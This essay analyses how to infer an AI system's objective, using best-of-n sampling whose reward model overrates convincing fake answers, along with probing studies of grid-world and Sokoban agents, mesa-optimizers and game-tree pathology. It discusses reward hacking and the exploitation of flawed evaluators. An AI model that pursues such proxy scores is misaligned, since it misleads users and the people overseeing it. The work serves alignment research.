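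An agent's objective is harder to infer from its behaviour when its mistakes follow a pattern. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to walk through a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a useless key. In these runs, the model reached the goal nearly 99% of the time but picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Random errors could be ignored, but errors that lean in one direction might come from a bias in how the model plans, or from some value it attaches to keys.

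The objective of a best-of-n system is easier to infer than a human's, because its planner is known. Engineers wrote the selection step, so anyone who reads the code can rule out that it picks the worst output by some reversed standard. This removes most of the absurd combinations of planner and objective, but a strictly behavioural account can't use the code as evidence. Even with the code, an observer doesn't know whether the number the system maximizes is its objective or an estimate of its objective.

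### What behaviour cannot predict

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that an observer's ability to predict what an agent will do next is also limited, even under generous assumptions. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function, and that the agent always chooses what it expects to be best and correctly predicts the effects of its choices in the environment where the observer watches it. The result matters here because an observer who could predict a system's behaviour might not need to know its exact goals.

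In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who take another drug, which holds their blood pressure constant. The AI might have learned either of two models of the disease, both of which match all the observed data exactly. For the new patients, one model predicts that the second treatment will succeed 80% of the time, against 20% for the first, while the other predicts 80% for the first treatment and 40% for the second. An observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, because its behaviour so far doesn't show which model it has learned.

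They also work out when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, the observer can rule out the first treatment only if two probabilities from the original data add up to more than 1: the probability that a patient given the second treatment has the relevant blood pressure and recovers, and the probability that a patient given the first treatment has it and does not recover. Since only 40% of the original patients had that blood pressure, the sum could not exceed 0.8, whatever the outcomes. The observer can therefore rule out a choice in the new situation only if that situation was common in the original data. An observer who knows only that something about the environment will change cannot rule out any choice.

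Observing an agent in several environments narrows the range of objectives it could have. But if the agent has learned to pursue a stand-in for the utility that the observer measures, and the observer has no information about how the two are related, the observer can't use the agent's behaviour to predict its choices in other environments.

A small search budget can also hide how the evaluator ranks fakes. Suppose that the evaluator ranks them first, but the policy writes one only once in a million draws instead of once in a hundred. At n = 6 the system returns a fake about six times in a million requests, so a tester who looks at a few thousand answers will probably see none, as would also happen if the evaluator ranked fakes last. At n = 1,000,000 the system returns a fake 63% of the time.

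### When no fact decides

Even a complete record of what a system would do at every budget could be consistent with more than one attribution of an objective. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman discuss attributions to language models in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote Goldstein and Lederman's statement of interpretationism in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when supposing that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

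Both single-goal hypotheses about best-of-n pass this test equally well. Read literally, the criterion implies both that the system wants high scores and that it wants good answers and mistakes fakes for them. An interpretationist could accept both, or could say there is no fact about which is correct. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Donald Davidson, another founder of the tradition, as holding that there is nothing more to a speaker's beliefs than what a fully informed interpreter could learn. On that view, there is no hidden fact about the system's goal that would break the tie.

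The two hypotheses predict different behaviour in systems that can take in new information. In the appraiser example, only someone who wants diamonds will reject the glass stone on learning that the appraisal was wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend tests of this sort for deception. In their example, a dog that whines at the door in order to play outside may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. Plain best-of-n cannot learn that a fake is worthless unless someone alters the evaluator, so no test of this kind can distinguish the two hypotheses in its case.

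An observer can also ask a language model what it believes. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient had kidney disease and whether to order a test. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted the answers well, and one stated probability accounted for over 90% of that predictive power. An observer could use the same method on a language model used as the evaluator. If it consistently judges the fake to be sound, a mistaken belief explains the high score. If it judges the fake to be worthless but still gives it the top score, the score is not its estimate of quality.

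Smolin and Wilder also found that these beliefs change while the weights stay fixed. They had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability after each. Differences between passages accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers. A model that reasons for longer may therefore act differently because its beliefs have changed, while its objective stays the same. An observer who compares such a system's behaviour at small and large reasoning budgets has to measure its beliefs at each budget before concluding anything about its objective.

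## Reading the objective from internal representations

Behaviour alone can't show whether a best-of-n system is pursuing high scores or pursuing good answers and mistaking fakes for them. Supporters of the representational account look for the difference inside the system. They hold that a system has an objective if an internal state carries information about an outcome, the system uses that state to choose its outputs, and editing the state changes its choice accordingly.

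A system's internal state can carry information that the rest of the system ignores, so researchers edit the state to test whether the system uses that information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello purely from lists of moves. Its developers trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to identify what was on each square from the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. The probe's error rate was 1.7%. But the activations might have held just a record of the moves, from which the probe had learned to reconstruct the board. The developers therefore edited the activations to match a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit.

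### What an evaluator's score represents

Goldstein and Levinstein survey several philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something. They apply these theories to language models, not evaluators, but we can also try them on the scores 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 in the three-answer example.

Informational theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is true if it is certain to be true given the state and suitable background conditions. Only fakes score 1.0 in the example, so by this definition the top score carries the information that the answer is a fake. Dretske could avoid this odd result because he thought a state's content depends on the information it carried towards the end of a learning period. If only excellent answers got top scores while the evaluator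 was learning, a top score represents excellence, and the evaluator misrepresents fakes as excellent.

Jerry Fodor required representations to have causal powers. The evaluator's score has them whenever best-of-n chooses between two candidates, since raising the sound answer's score from 0.8 to 1.1 makes best-of-n choose it over a fake one scored in between. Fodor also required representations to interact as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning. The score meets this requirement poorly, because the selection step can only compare numbers.

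According to structural theories, a representation shares the structure of what it represents, as a map does. The scores rank weak and sound answers correctly but misplace fakes, like a map with one town in the wrong place. But a single scale has so little structure that the scores could equally well map length or persuasiveness. Goldstein and Levinstein accept the general point that many things can share one structure, so structure alone doesn't determine what a state represents.

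On teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever evolution or a similar process selected it to track, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough. If training selected the evaluator for tracking quality, a score of 1.0 for a fake is an error. That would favour the interpretation that the system wants good answers, but the result depends on how we describe what the evaluator was selected to track. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies, but on Karen Neander's theory they represent small, dark, moving objects, not flies. By the same reasoning, a reward model's score may represent how good an answer looks to human raters, in which case a high score for a convincing fake would not be an error.

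Under the informational, causal and teleosemantic theories, the score would therefore represent something, though not the same thing under all three. The structural theory gives only weak support to the claim that the score represents anything.

### From representing an outcome to pursuing it

Even a score that represents quality isn't a goal until something acts on it. When engineers score answers for harmfulness, their system keeps the answer with the lowest score, and nobody would say its objective is harm. Changing one line of code in the search procedure would make the system return the most harmful answer using the same scoring network. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that beliefs and desires require dispositions to act as well as internal representations. The representational account therefore can't place the whole objective in the evaluator, because the search procedure determines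 whether the system seeks or avoids the outcome that the evaluator specifies.

The account is still attractive for systems with a separate evaluator. Researchers can read the score without a probe because it is an explicit number, and it stays the same at every budget. Goldstein and Levinstein expect AI systems to be easier to judge by their representations than by their behaviour, because researchers have complete access to the internals.

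But a fixed score can have very different effects at different budgets. Correcting the fake's score changes no output at n = 1 and nearly every output at n = 1000. If an objective has to be in use to count as one, a constant score doesn't prove that the objective is constant.

A score can also have little effect at a large budget. Some search procedures return the most common answer among the draws. If such a procedure used the evaluator only to break ties, and ties occurred on one request in a hundred, no edit to the scores could change more than 1% of outputs. The evaluator would still contain an explicit ranking of answers, but the most common draw would determine almost all outputs.

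### A language model's map of a grid

When the policy largely determines a system's choices, researchers have to look for a representation of the goal in its activations. Arghal and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained a text grid, with symbols for walls, open squares, the model's position and a goal square, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. The grids measured 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

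The model mostly behaved as if it were trying to reach the goal. All its moves were optimal on open floors, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The exception was its tendency to pick up useless keys. When a grid had two equally short routes and a key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

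They then trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. The probes classified each square as the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. The best probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% on grids of side 11, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. It correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal squares but often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too. Its best single guess was on average less than two squares from the true location, even on the largest grids. The activations therefore contain a rough map, with the goal and the model in approximately the right places and little detail about walls.

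If the model acts on the decoded map, its mistakes should often be sensible moves on that map. Arghal and colleagues compared each move with the shortest routes on the true grid and on the decoded map.

| Grid side | Moves optimal on true grid | Moves optimal on decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
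| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes fitted the map that the probe found, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map of the grid. However, its moves fitted the true grid better than the probe's map at every grid size. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the probe's map were right on the true grid. The probe's map may not be what guides the model, because a language model can refer back to any part of its prompt when it chooses a move.

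As the model reasoned, the map probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, and both the goal and the model's own position became harder to read from its activations. Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, it was more accurate before reasoning, but even then it got all of the first five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the surroundings towards the choice of the next action. However, a probe for the distance to the goal became slightly more accurate, with its average error falling from 3.16 steps to 2.67.

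The encoding of the goal's location probably weakened during reasoning because the location was less useful once the model had selected a move. If the objective were just that encoding, it would have partly disappeared while the model was working out how to reach the goal. Reasoning adds computation without changing the weights, so a tester who compares activations at two reasoning budgets may find different contents even though the goal is the same.

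Arghal and colleagues also edited the activations. They took pairs of grids in which either the goal or the model's position differed, so that the best moves differed too, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer changed none of the 456 choices they tested. Copying every layer at once always changed the choice, but it also replaces everything the model has computed at those points in the text, which is close to giving it the other grid or the other answer. The experiment shows that the activations affect the model's choice, but it does not isolate a state that encodes the goal.

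Even a more precise edit would not settle whether the model has a goal or only represents one. A model told to avoid the goal square would also need to know where it was, so the probes found something more like a belief about the square's location than a desire to reach it. Better evidence would be a state that differs between a model told to reach the square and one told to avoid it, and that reverses the model's moves when researchers edit it. The probes also had no category for keys, so they can't show whether the model encoded keys as worth collecting. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that agents like this one get their goals from a user's prompt, which makes it less clear that the goals are their own.

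### Networks that learn to plan

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a model that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. That goal may differ from the objective its developers trained it on.

Some of the most detailed evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a small network design that plays Sokoban well without any programmed search. Training rewards the network for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step.

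Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read which way the network would next push a box off each square. The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a simple but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one and edited the activations to favour the long one. With edits to the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

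A trial counted as a success only if the network also solved the level, so the edits changed the route but not the result. This suggests that they altered the network's plan without changing its goal.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans on harder levels. The network seldom followed their edits when these would have left a box obviously stuck. When they stopped making edits that favoured a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. This suggests that something other than the current plan determines the network's objective. But they note that the edits may have failed because each changed only one square, so the activations for other squares still contradicted it.

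Both teams also gave the network extra thinking time by making it stand still at the start of a level. Bush and colleagues found that the decoded plans became more accurate with each round of computation. In the 2024 study, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, though the rate fell slightly beyond 16. The extra time helped on levels where placing the first box too soon can block the rest. Without it, the network pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early. The activations suggest that the extra time simply let the same network make a longer and more accurate plan. Someone who watched only the moves might instead conclude that it changed the network's objective from getting a box onto a target as soon as possible to solving the level.

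### A preference that no value encodes

Plans are easier to find in a network's internal representations than values are. The 2024 team trained a probe to read the value the network assigned to each plan, but the probe failed. The team concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare complete plans and pick the one with the highest value.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same network's weights and found a simpler way to read its plans. Each of the network's 96 channels is a grid of activations laid over the board, and 59 of them store routes. For example, high activation on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Editing the channels for box movements changed the network's next move as intended in 86.3% of trials.

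The weights also show how the network builds a plan. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. A route that runs into a wall picks up negative activation, which spreads back along the route and erases it. When two routes for a box conflict, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations act as values as well as plans, since they determine which route the network keeps, and call the network a mesa-optimizer.

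These values omit part of the training reward, the 0.1 penalty for each step. A long route should therefore have a lower value than a short one, but the activations don't reflect length at all. The network still tends to take short routes, because a short route usually connects a box to a target before a long one can. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

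The preference for short routes affects the network's behavior in level after level, yet no internal state represents shortness as a goal. A strict representational account would therefore exclude this preference from the network's objective. A looser account could count any preference built into the way plans develop, but this would include too much. For instance, when two routes are equally good, a small imbalance in the weights makes the network push a box down before pushing it right. Nothing in the activations shows that the preference for short routes is part of the objective while the preference for going down is a quirk. The obvious difference is that the training reward penalized extra steps and did not depend on direction.

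## Reading the objective from what the system was built to do

Under the design-intent account, a system's objective is what its makers built, trained or selected it to achieve, so a system can fail at its objective every time without acquiring a different one. The Sokoban network's two tendencies differ in origin on this account, because only the preference for short routes reflects something its trainers rewarded.

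### Function and malfunction

Philosophers developed this idea for tools and bodily organs. On one view, an artefact gets its function from its makers' intentions, so a prototype aircraft that never leaves the ground is still for flying. Larry Wright's paper "Functions" (1973) proposed a historical view that also covers organs, in which a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Ruth Millikan and others built this into the theory of selected-effect functions, which says that a thing's function depends on what earlier things of its kind did that led to their being copied. On this theory, the function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, even though few of them do.

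Both views allow for malfunction, because they judge a thing by a standard other than its present behaviour. Both also allow for failure without malfunction. A wristwatch that stops on the ocean floor isn't defective if its makers built it for dry land. Similarly, the evaluator in the three-answer example may be good enough for comparing a handful of ordinary answers. If its makers built it for that, no part of the thousand-draw system is broken, and the system fails because someone uses the evaluator outside the conditions it was made for.

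Developers can select an AI system for something they did not intend. Suppose they want sound advice but keep whichever version of a model users rate highest, and advice that only seems sound earns the best ratings. This fake advice is a failure on the intention view, but on the selected-effect view it helps explain why this version exists, so producing it is arguably part of the model's function. The design-intent account is therefore two accounts, which disagree about any system trained or selected with a faulty measure. They agree about best-of-n if the engineers added the search later and nobody chose the large number of samples for the sake of the fake advice.

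Dennett's third stance, the design stance, applies the same idea to prediction. Someone who takes this stance towards an alarm clock expects it to ring at the set time, without knowing anything about its springs or circuits. The prediction assumes that the clock works as designed, so if it is broken, the observer has to return to the physical stance.

### When looking further ahead makes a program play worse

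Game-playing programs are a well-studied case where more search with an unchanged evaluator can make outputs worse. A standard program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. It then works backwards by the minimax rule, assuming it will choose the highest-scoring move on its own turns and its opponent will choose the lowest-scoring one. In chess and checkers, however, looking further ahead almost always improved play.

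Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered games in which searching ahead makes the resulting values less reliable. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, recalls that in his first simple model, the values from a search were slightly less reliable than the values the evaluation function gave directly. The effect is now called game-tree pathology or lookahead pathology.

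Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that searching deeper can make a program choose worse moves. He used a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. Players take turns cutting a board of randomly placed ones and zeros in half and discarding one half, and the last remaining square decides who wins. The evaluation function counts the ones. Nau calculated how often a program finds the right move when one option wins and the other loses, where a coin toss would be right half the time. With 15 moves left, a program that looks one move ahead is right 58.8% of the time. Looking five moves ahead reduces this to 56.3%, and looking 13 ahead reduces it to 50.1%. Looking 14 ahead gets close enough to the end of the game to be right every time.

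The evaluation function becomes much more accurate as the game goes on. With three moves left, a program that looks only one move ahead is right 94.7% of the time. Deep searches evaluate later positions than shallow ones, so their evaluations are more accurate, but they still choose worse moves.

Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, explain how this can happen. Suppose the evaluation function mistakes wins for losses, or losses for wins, with probability e, independently for each position. If the program has two moves to choose from, looking one move ahead misjudges its own position with the following probabilities:

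| The two moves | Chance of misjudging the position | With e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both win | e² | 1% |
| One wins, one loses | e(1 − e) | 9% |
| Both lose | 1 − (1 − e)² | 19% |

If both moves lose, the program only has to overrate one of them to rate the position as a win, whereas if both win, it has to misjudge both to rate the position as a loss. With b losing moves, the chance of mistaking a loss for a win is 1 − (1 − e)ᵇ. The same formula gave the share of fakes in best-of-n, where e was 0.01, and both are instances of the winner's curse.

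In Pearl's game, both moves lose in about 38% of positions, only one wins in 47%, and both win in 15%. Averaged over these cases, one level of search raises a 10% error rate to about 12%, and a second level raises it to 14%.

Beal and Nau both concluded that this doesn't happen in chess because neighbouring positions tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, where all nearby positions have the same winner, two levels of search cut a 10% error rate to between 2% and 4%. The error rate falls because the winning side has several ways to stay ahead, and the search misjudges the position only if it gets all of them wrong on some line of play. Nau also simulated a version of the game in which neighbouring positions have similar strength. With 14 moves left, looking 12 moves ahead instead of one raised accuracy from 87.7% to 98.1%.

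Later work identified three main factors that make pathology more likely: many moves to choose from, differences in value between nearby positions, and an evaluation function with low granularity, meaning that it can return only a few distinct values. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) studied all three together in *When is it better not to look ahead?*. The number of moves matters partly because of ties. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) proved that under certain conditions a deep search with enough moves per turn will usually give every option the same top score, which forces a random choice. In simulations of Pearl's game with seven moves left, looking five moves ahead instead of one raised accuracy from 76.2% to 81.1% when players had two options per turn, but lowered it from 59.4% to 53.8% when they had five. Coarse evaluations also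 make ties more common.

Pathology also occurs in real games, though usually only in some positions. Zuckerman and colleagues report that it occurred in 5.5% to 9.2% of the chess endgame positions examined in the 2010 study, and in 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile game. In the African board game kalah, it occurred throughout when players had enough moves to choose from.

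Pearl proposed another reason why most real games avoid this pathology. He showed that in one class of games, deeper search helps only if the evaluation function's errors fall by more than half with each extra level. Few evaluation functions improve that fast, but real games can end suddenly, and a search that reaches such an ending gets its exact value. Abramson tested this idea in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013, first presented in 1985), using an evaluation function that could recognize some forced wins mid-game. In every case where counting ones had made deeper search harmful, the new function removed the pathology.

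### Monte Carlo tree search with perfect evaluations

Many modern programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. In its most common form, called UCT, the program repeatedly follows a line of play, favouring moves with good average results or few visits so far. It evaluates one new position at the end of the line and includes the result in the average of every position along the way. When it reaches its search limit, it plays the move with the best average.

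Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested UCT on artificial games in which every position is a win for one player. Whenever a player has a winning move, each of the other moves loses with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. They took the evaluations from the distribution of scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to winning and losing positions. They varied the critical rate, the number of moves, the source of the evaluations and the strength of exploration. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations.

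The critical rate mattered most. When it was 1, so that every mistake lost the game, large budgets led to worse first moves than 10 iterations did, regardless of the other settings. At 0.9 the effect appeared mainly with many moves per turn and strong exploration, and at 0.5 it almost vanished. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates above 0.9 for 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, but left open whether UCT shows the same pathology in real games.

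They also proved that strong enough exploration can cause the decline even if every evaluation is correct. In a game with two moves per turn and a critical rate of 1, all the positions the program can reach after the right first move and one reply are wins for it, compared with half after the wrong first move. Two moves later the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and two moves after that they are 69% and 66%. A program that explores evenly and averages its results therefore becomes less able to tell the two first moves apart as it searches deeper, whereas minimax would choose correctly from the same evaluations.

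In this case the evaluator makes no mistakes, but the search rule wastes the information the evaluator provides. If the program applied the evaluator directly to the two first moves, it would choose the right one. More search can therefore make the program choose a move that its evaluator scores lower. In best-of-n, more search never lowers the average evaluator score of the chosen output.

### Playing badly and wanting to lose

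Observers say that these programs play badly, not that they want to lose. A behavioural account partly supports this description. As accuracy falls towards chance, the hypothesis that the program wants to win predicts its moves less and less well, but the hypothesis that it wants to lose predicts them no better. On the design-intent account, the program's purpose is to win even when its moves are random.

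The thousand-draw system is a harder case because it returns fakes far more often than it would by chance. But a consistent error is not necessarily a preference. A chess program might overrate positions in which one of its knights is deep in enemy territory and about to be captured. The further ahead it looks, the more reliably it reaches such positions. Most people would still say that it misjudges those positions.

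They would say so because a chess program's evaluation function estimates the chance of winning and can be wrong about it, so its errors resemble false beliefs. *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching* (Chi and Nau, 2013) describes such errors similarly, saying that an evaluation function fails to give "a correct opinion" when it rates a lost position at least as high as a won one. In the paper's kalah games, when the function rated a lost position at least as high as an alternative, the alternative was a win 26% of the time.

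If a programmer instead wanted a program to advance its knights as far as possible, whether or not it won, a high score for an advanced knight would define the program's objective. The score couldn't be wrong about the chance of winning, because it wouldn't estimate that chance. Someone who wanted the program to win could only complain that it had the wrong objective.

Whether a score is an estimate also affects how a program should combine scores. Suppose two moves both score 0.6. If the score defines the program's objective, having both moves is worth no more than having one, so the position is worth 0.6, as minimax assumes. If the scores are independent probabilities that each move wins, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. In *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, a 1985 study, Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013) compared minimax with this "product rule" in Pearl's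 game. They had the two rules play each board twice, swapping sides, and counted only boards on which one rule won both games. The product rule won 61% of these contests when both rules looked six moves ahead, but minimax won 56% when both looked three ahead. A compromise between the rules beat minimax in 73% of contests at six moves. The product rule makes sense only if the score is an estimate, and the researchers judged each rule by the games it won, not by the scores it reached.

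### Is a reward model's score an estimate?

A reward model predicts people's preferences, so its score can be wrong. If raters would reject the fake answer after looking at it, its top score is a false prediction, and the thousand-draw system resembles the chess program with the overrated knight.

If the raters would also prefer the fake, the prediction is correct, and the people who chose to measure quality by raters' preferences made the error.

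The search procedure complicates this, because best-of-n selects the answer with the highest score, however unreliable that score may be. Yu, Wu and Block's penalty for unusual answers instead lowers a score when the reward model is likely to be wrong, which would be pointless if the score defined the system's purpose. The same reward model can therefore serve as an estimate in one system and as something close to a preference in another.

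Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a reward an engineer writes by hand is evidence of what the engineer wanted, not a definition of it. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward that covers targets, dirt and grass, and tests it on maps with nothing else. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. A reward that penalized lava would have led to the same behaviour on her test maps, so the robot should consider that reward about as likely to be what she meant as the one she wrote.

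They make this precise by assuming that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp( β × average intended reward of the resulting behaviour in the test environment )

Here β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intended reward, given the written one. The robot samples several plausible rewards and picks a route that does well even under the worst of them. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

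The same reasoning applies to the three-answer example. Suppose the makers could have chosen either the actual evaluator or one that scores fakes 0, and we initially think it equally likely that they regard fakes as worthless or as excellent. Let β be 10. If they tested the system at n = 6, learning that they chose the actual evaluator only reduces the probability that they regard fakes as worthless from 50% to 42%. If they do regard fakes as worthless, choosing the actual evaluator at that budget would have lowered mean intended quality only from 0.791 to 0.745. If they tested it at n = 1000 and still kept the evaluator, the probability falls below 0.1%. A top score for fakes is therefore strong evidence of what the makers wanted only if they had seen the results of heavy search with that evaluator.

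Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They also acknowledge that their simple model of designers' mistakes doesn't cover people who consistently err in the same direction.

### Where intent is vague or divided

Inverse reward design assumes that there is a true reward to infer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on it, says the designer knows this reward "implicitly". Real intentions may be less definite. Developers who want a model to be helpful may never have decided whether a comforting answer that leaves out bad news counts as helpful. If search starts to favour such answers, the developers' intentions may not determine whether the system is failing.

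A composite system can also have several makers: one company may train the policy, another the reward model, and a third may combine them with a search procedure. Each part has its own function, and the function of a policy trained with Compute Aligned Training even refers to a particular search. The natural solution is to take the whole system's purpose from whoever assembled it, as we take a clock's purpose from the clockmaker rather than the supplier of its springs.

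This solution makes the objective depend on facts outside the system. Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters. An owner in Panama later chooses it because it also accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting that coin would have been an error in the United States but is the machine's purpose in Panama, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

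Suppose, similarly, that a propaganda firm buys the thousand-draw system because it produces convincing fakes. Nearly every output then counts as a success for the firm's copy and a failure for the original, though the two have the same weights, code and behaviour. Someone who thinks a system's objective must be a fact about the system itself will take this as a refutation of the view that the objective depends on what the system was built to do. A defender can reply that a paperweight may be identical to a stone on a beach, yet only the paperweight is for holding down paper.

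### Purpose and prediction

The account also leads to bad predictions. Anyone who assumes the thousand-draw system does what its makers intended will expect sound answers, but it almost always returns fakes. The evaluator's ranking and the policy's probabilities predict its output far better.

A defender can reply that a system's purpose is meant to provide a standard for judging its behaviour, not a way to predict it. Knowing that a heart is for pumping blood lets a doctor recognize heart failure, but the doctor needs physiology to predict how the patient will do. Similarly, terms like "reward hacking" and "model error" presuppose a standard that the system's outputs can fall short of, and that standard can't come from the outputs or the scores.

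This reply is convincing about purpose, but it weakens the claim that a system's purpose is its objective. A developer who asks what a system's objective is before raising its search budget usually wants to know what the system will do. The design-intent account tells the developer how to judge the outputs once they appear. It also helps with repairs, because a change to a game-playing program counts as a repair only if the program is meant to win. Systems with the same purpose can need repairs in different parts. Abramson fixed the board-splitting program by changing its evaluation function, whereas UCT with perfect evaluations would need a different search rule.

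## What divides the positions, and interventions that test them

Engineers could repair the three-answer system by retraining the evaluator to score fakes 0, or by retraining the policy to write a sound answer wherever it would have written a fake. After the evaluator repair, the probability that the system returns a sound answer is 1 − 0.51ⁿ. After the policy repair, half of all draws are sound, so the probability is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

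At n = 6 these probabilities are 98.2% and 98.4%, and they never differ by much more than one percentage point. Even at n = 2, where the gap is widest, someone who counted only sound answers would need nearly 30,000 outputs from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet people who place the objective in different parts of the system disagree about which repair changed the objective.

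On the evaluator view, only the evaluator repair gave the system a new goal. After the policy repair, the evaluator still ranked fakes highest, but the policy no longer produced any for the search to choose. On the policy view, the policy repair changed the goal, and the evaluator repair only filtered the same policy's outputs better. Anyone who includes the search in the objective has to say that both repairs changed it, because the quantity that best-of-n maximizes, as Amini and colleagues derived it, depends on both the evaluator's ranking and the policy's probabilities. If the score is only an estimate of quality, neither repair changed the goal.

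### Telling the repaired systems apart

Engineers can tell the two repaired systems apart by adding a fake to the candidates by hand. The system with the repaired evaluator returns a fake only if all n of its own draws are also fakes, which happens once in a trillion requests at n = 6. The system with the repaired policy returns the planted fake every time, because its evaluator still gives fakes the top score.

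Reducing n to 1 has the opposite effect. The system with the repaired policy never returns a fake, while the one with the repaired evaluator returns a fake once in a hundred requests, because the evaluator's scores no longer affect the output.

These tests also help predict which repair will last. Suppose the developer later switches to a newer language model that writes fakes once in a hundred draws. A repaired evaluator will keep rejecting them, but a thousand-draw system that had only its policy repaired will go back to returning fakes almost every time. If the developer switches to a new evaluator that overrates fakes, the repaired policy will still protect the system because it doesn't produce any. People who disagree about where the objective lies can agree on these predictions.

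### Sources of the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about how much search it takes to reveal an objective. With unlimited draws, the original system always returns a fake and both repaired systems always return a sound answer. By that standard, both repairs changed the objective, and raising the number of draws, n, never does. But at n = 6, the budget in use, the original system already returns a sound answer 92.6% of the time. Someone who judges by that budget will conclude that neither repair changed the objective much, and that raising n to 1,000 changes it almost completely.

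Judging a system by unlimited search gives one answer for all budgets, but that answer can depend on outputs that no realistic search would find. A policy that produces a fake once in 10³⁰ draws has the same limit as one that produces it once in a hundred. It is also unclear which quantity should be unlimited. Under the softer selection rule, the share of fakes levels off as n grows, but it approaches 100% if λ grows as well.

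People also disagree about dispositions that never operate. After the policy repair, the evaluator would still give its top score to a fake answer, but the policy never writes one. Someone afraid of snakes who moves to Ireland, which has no wild snakes, is still afraid of them. The evaluator's preference for fakes is similar, because a planted fake triggers it without any change to the system. The comparison is harder to make for an evaluator at n = 1, because its scores affect the output only if someone changes the search.

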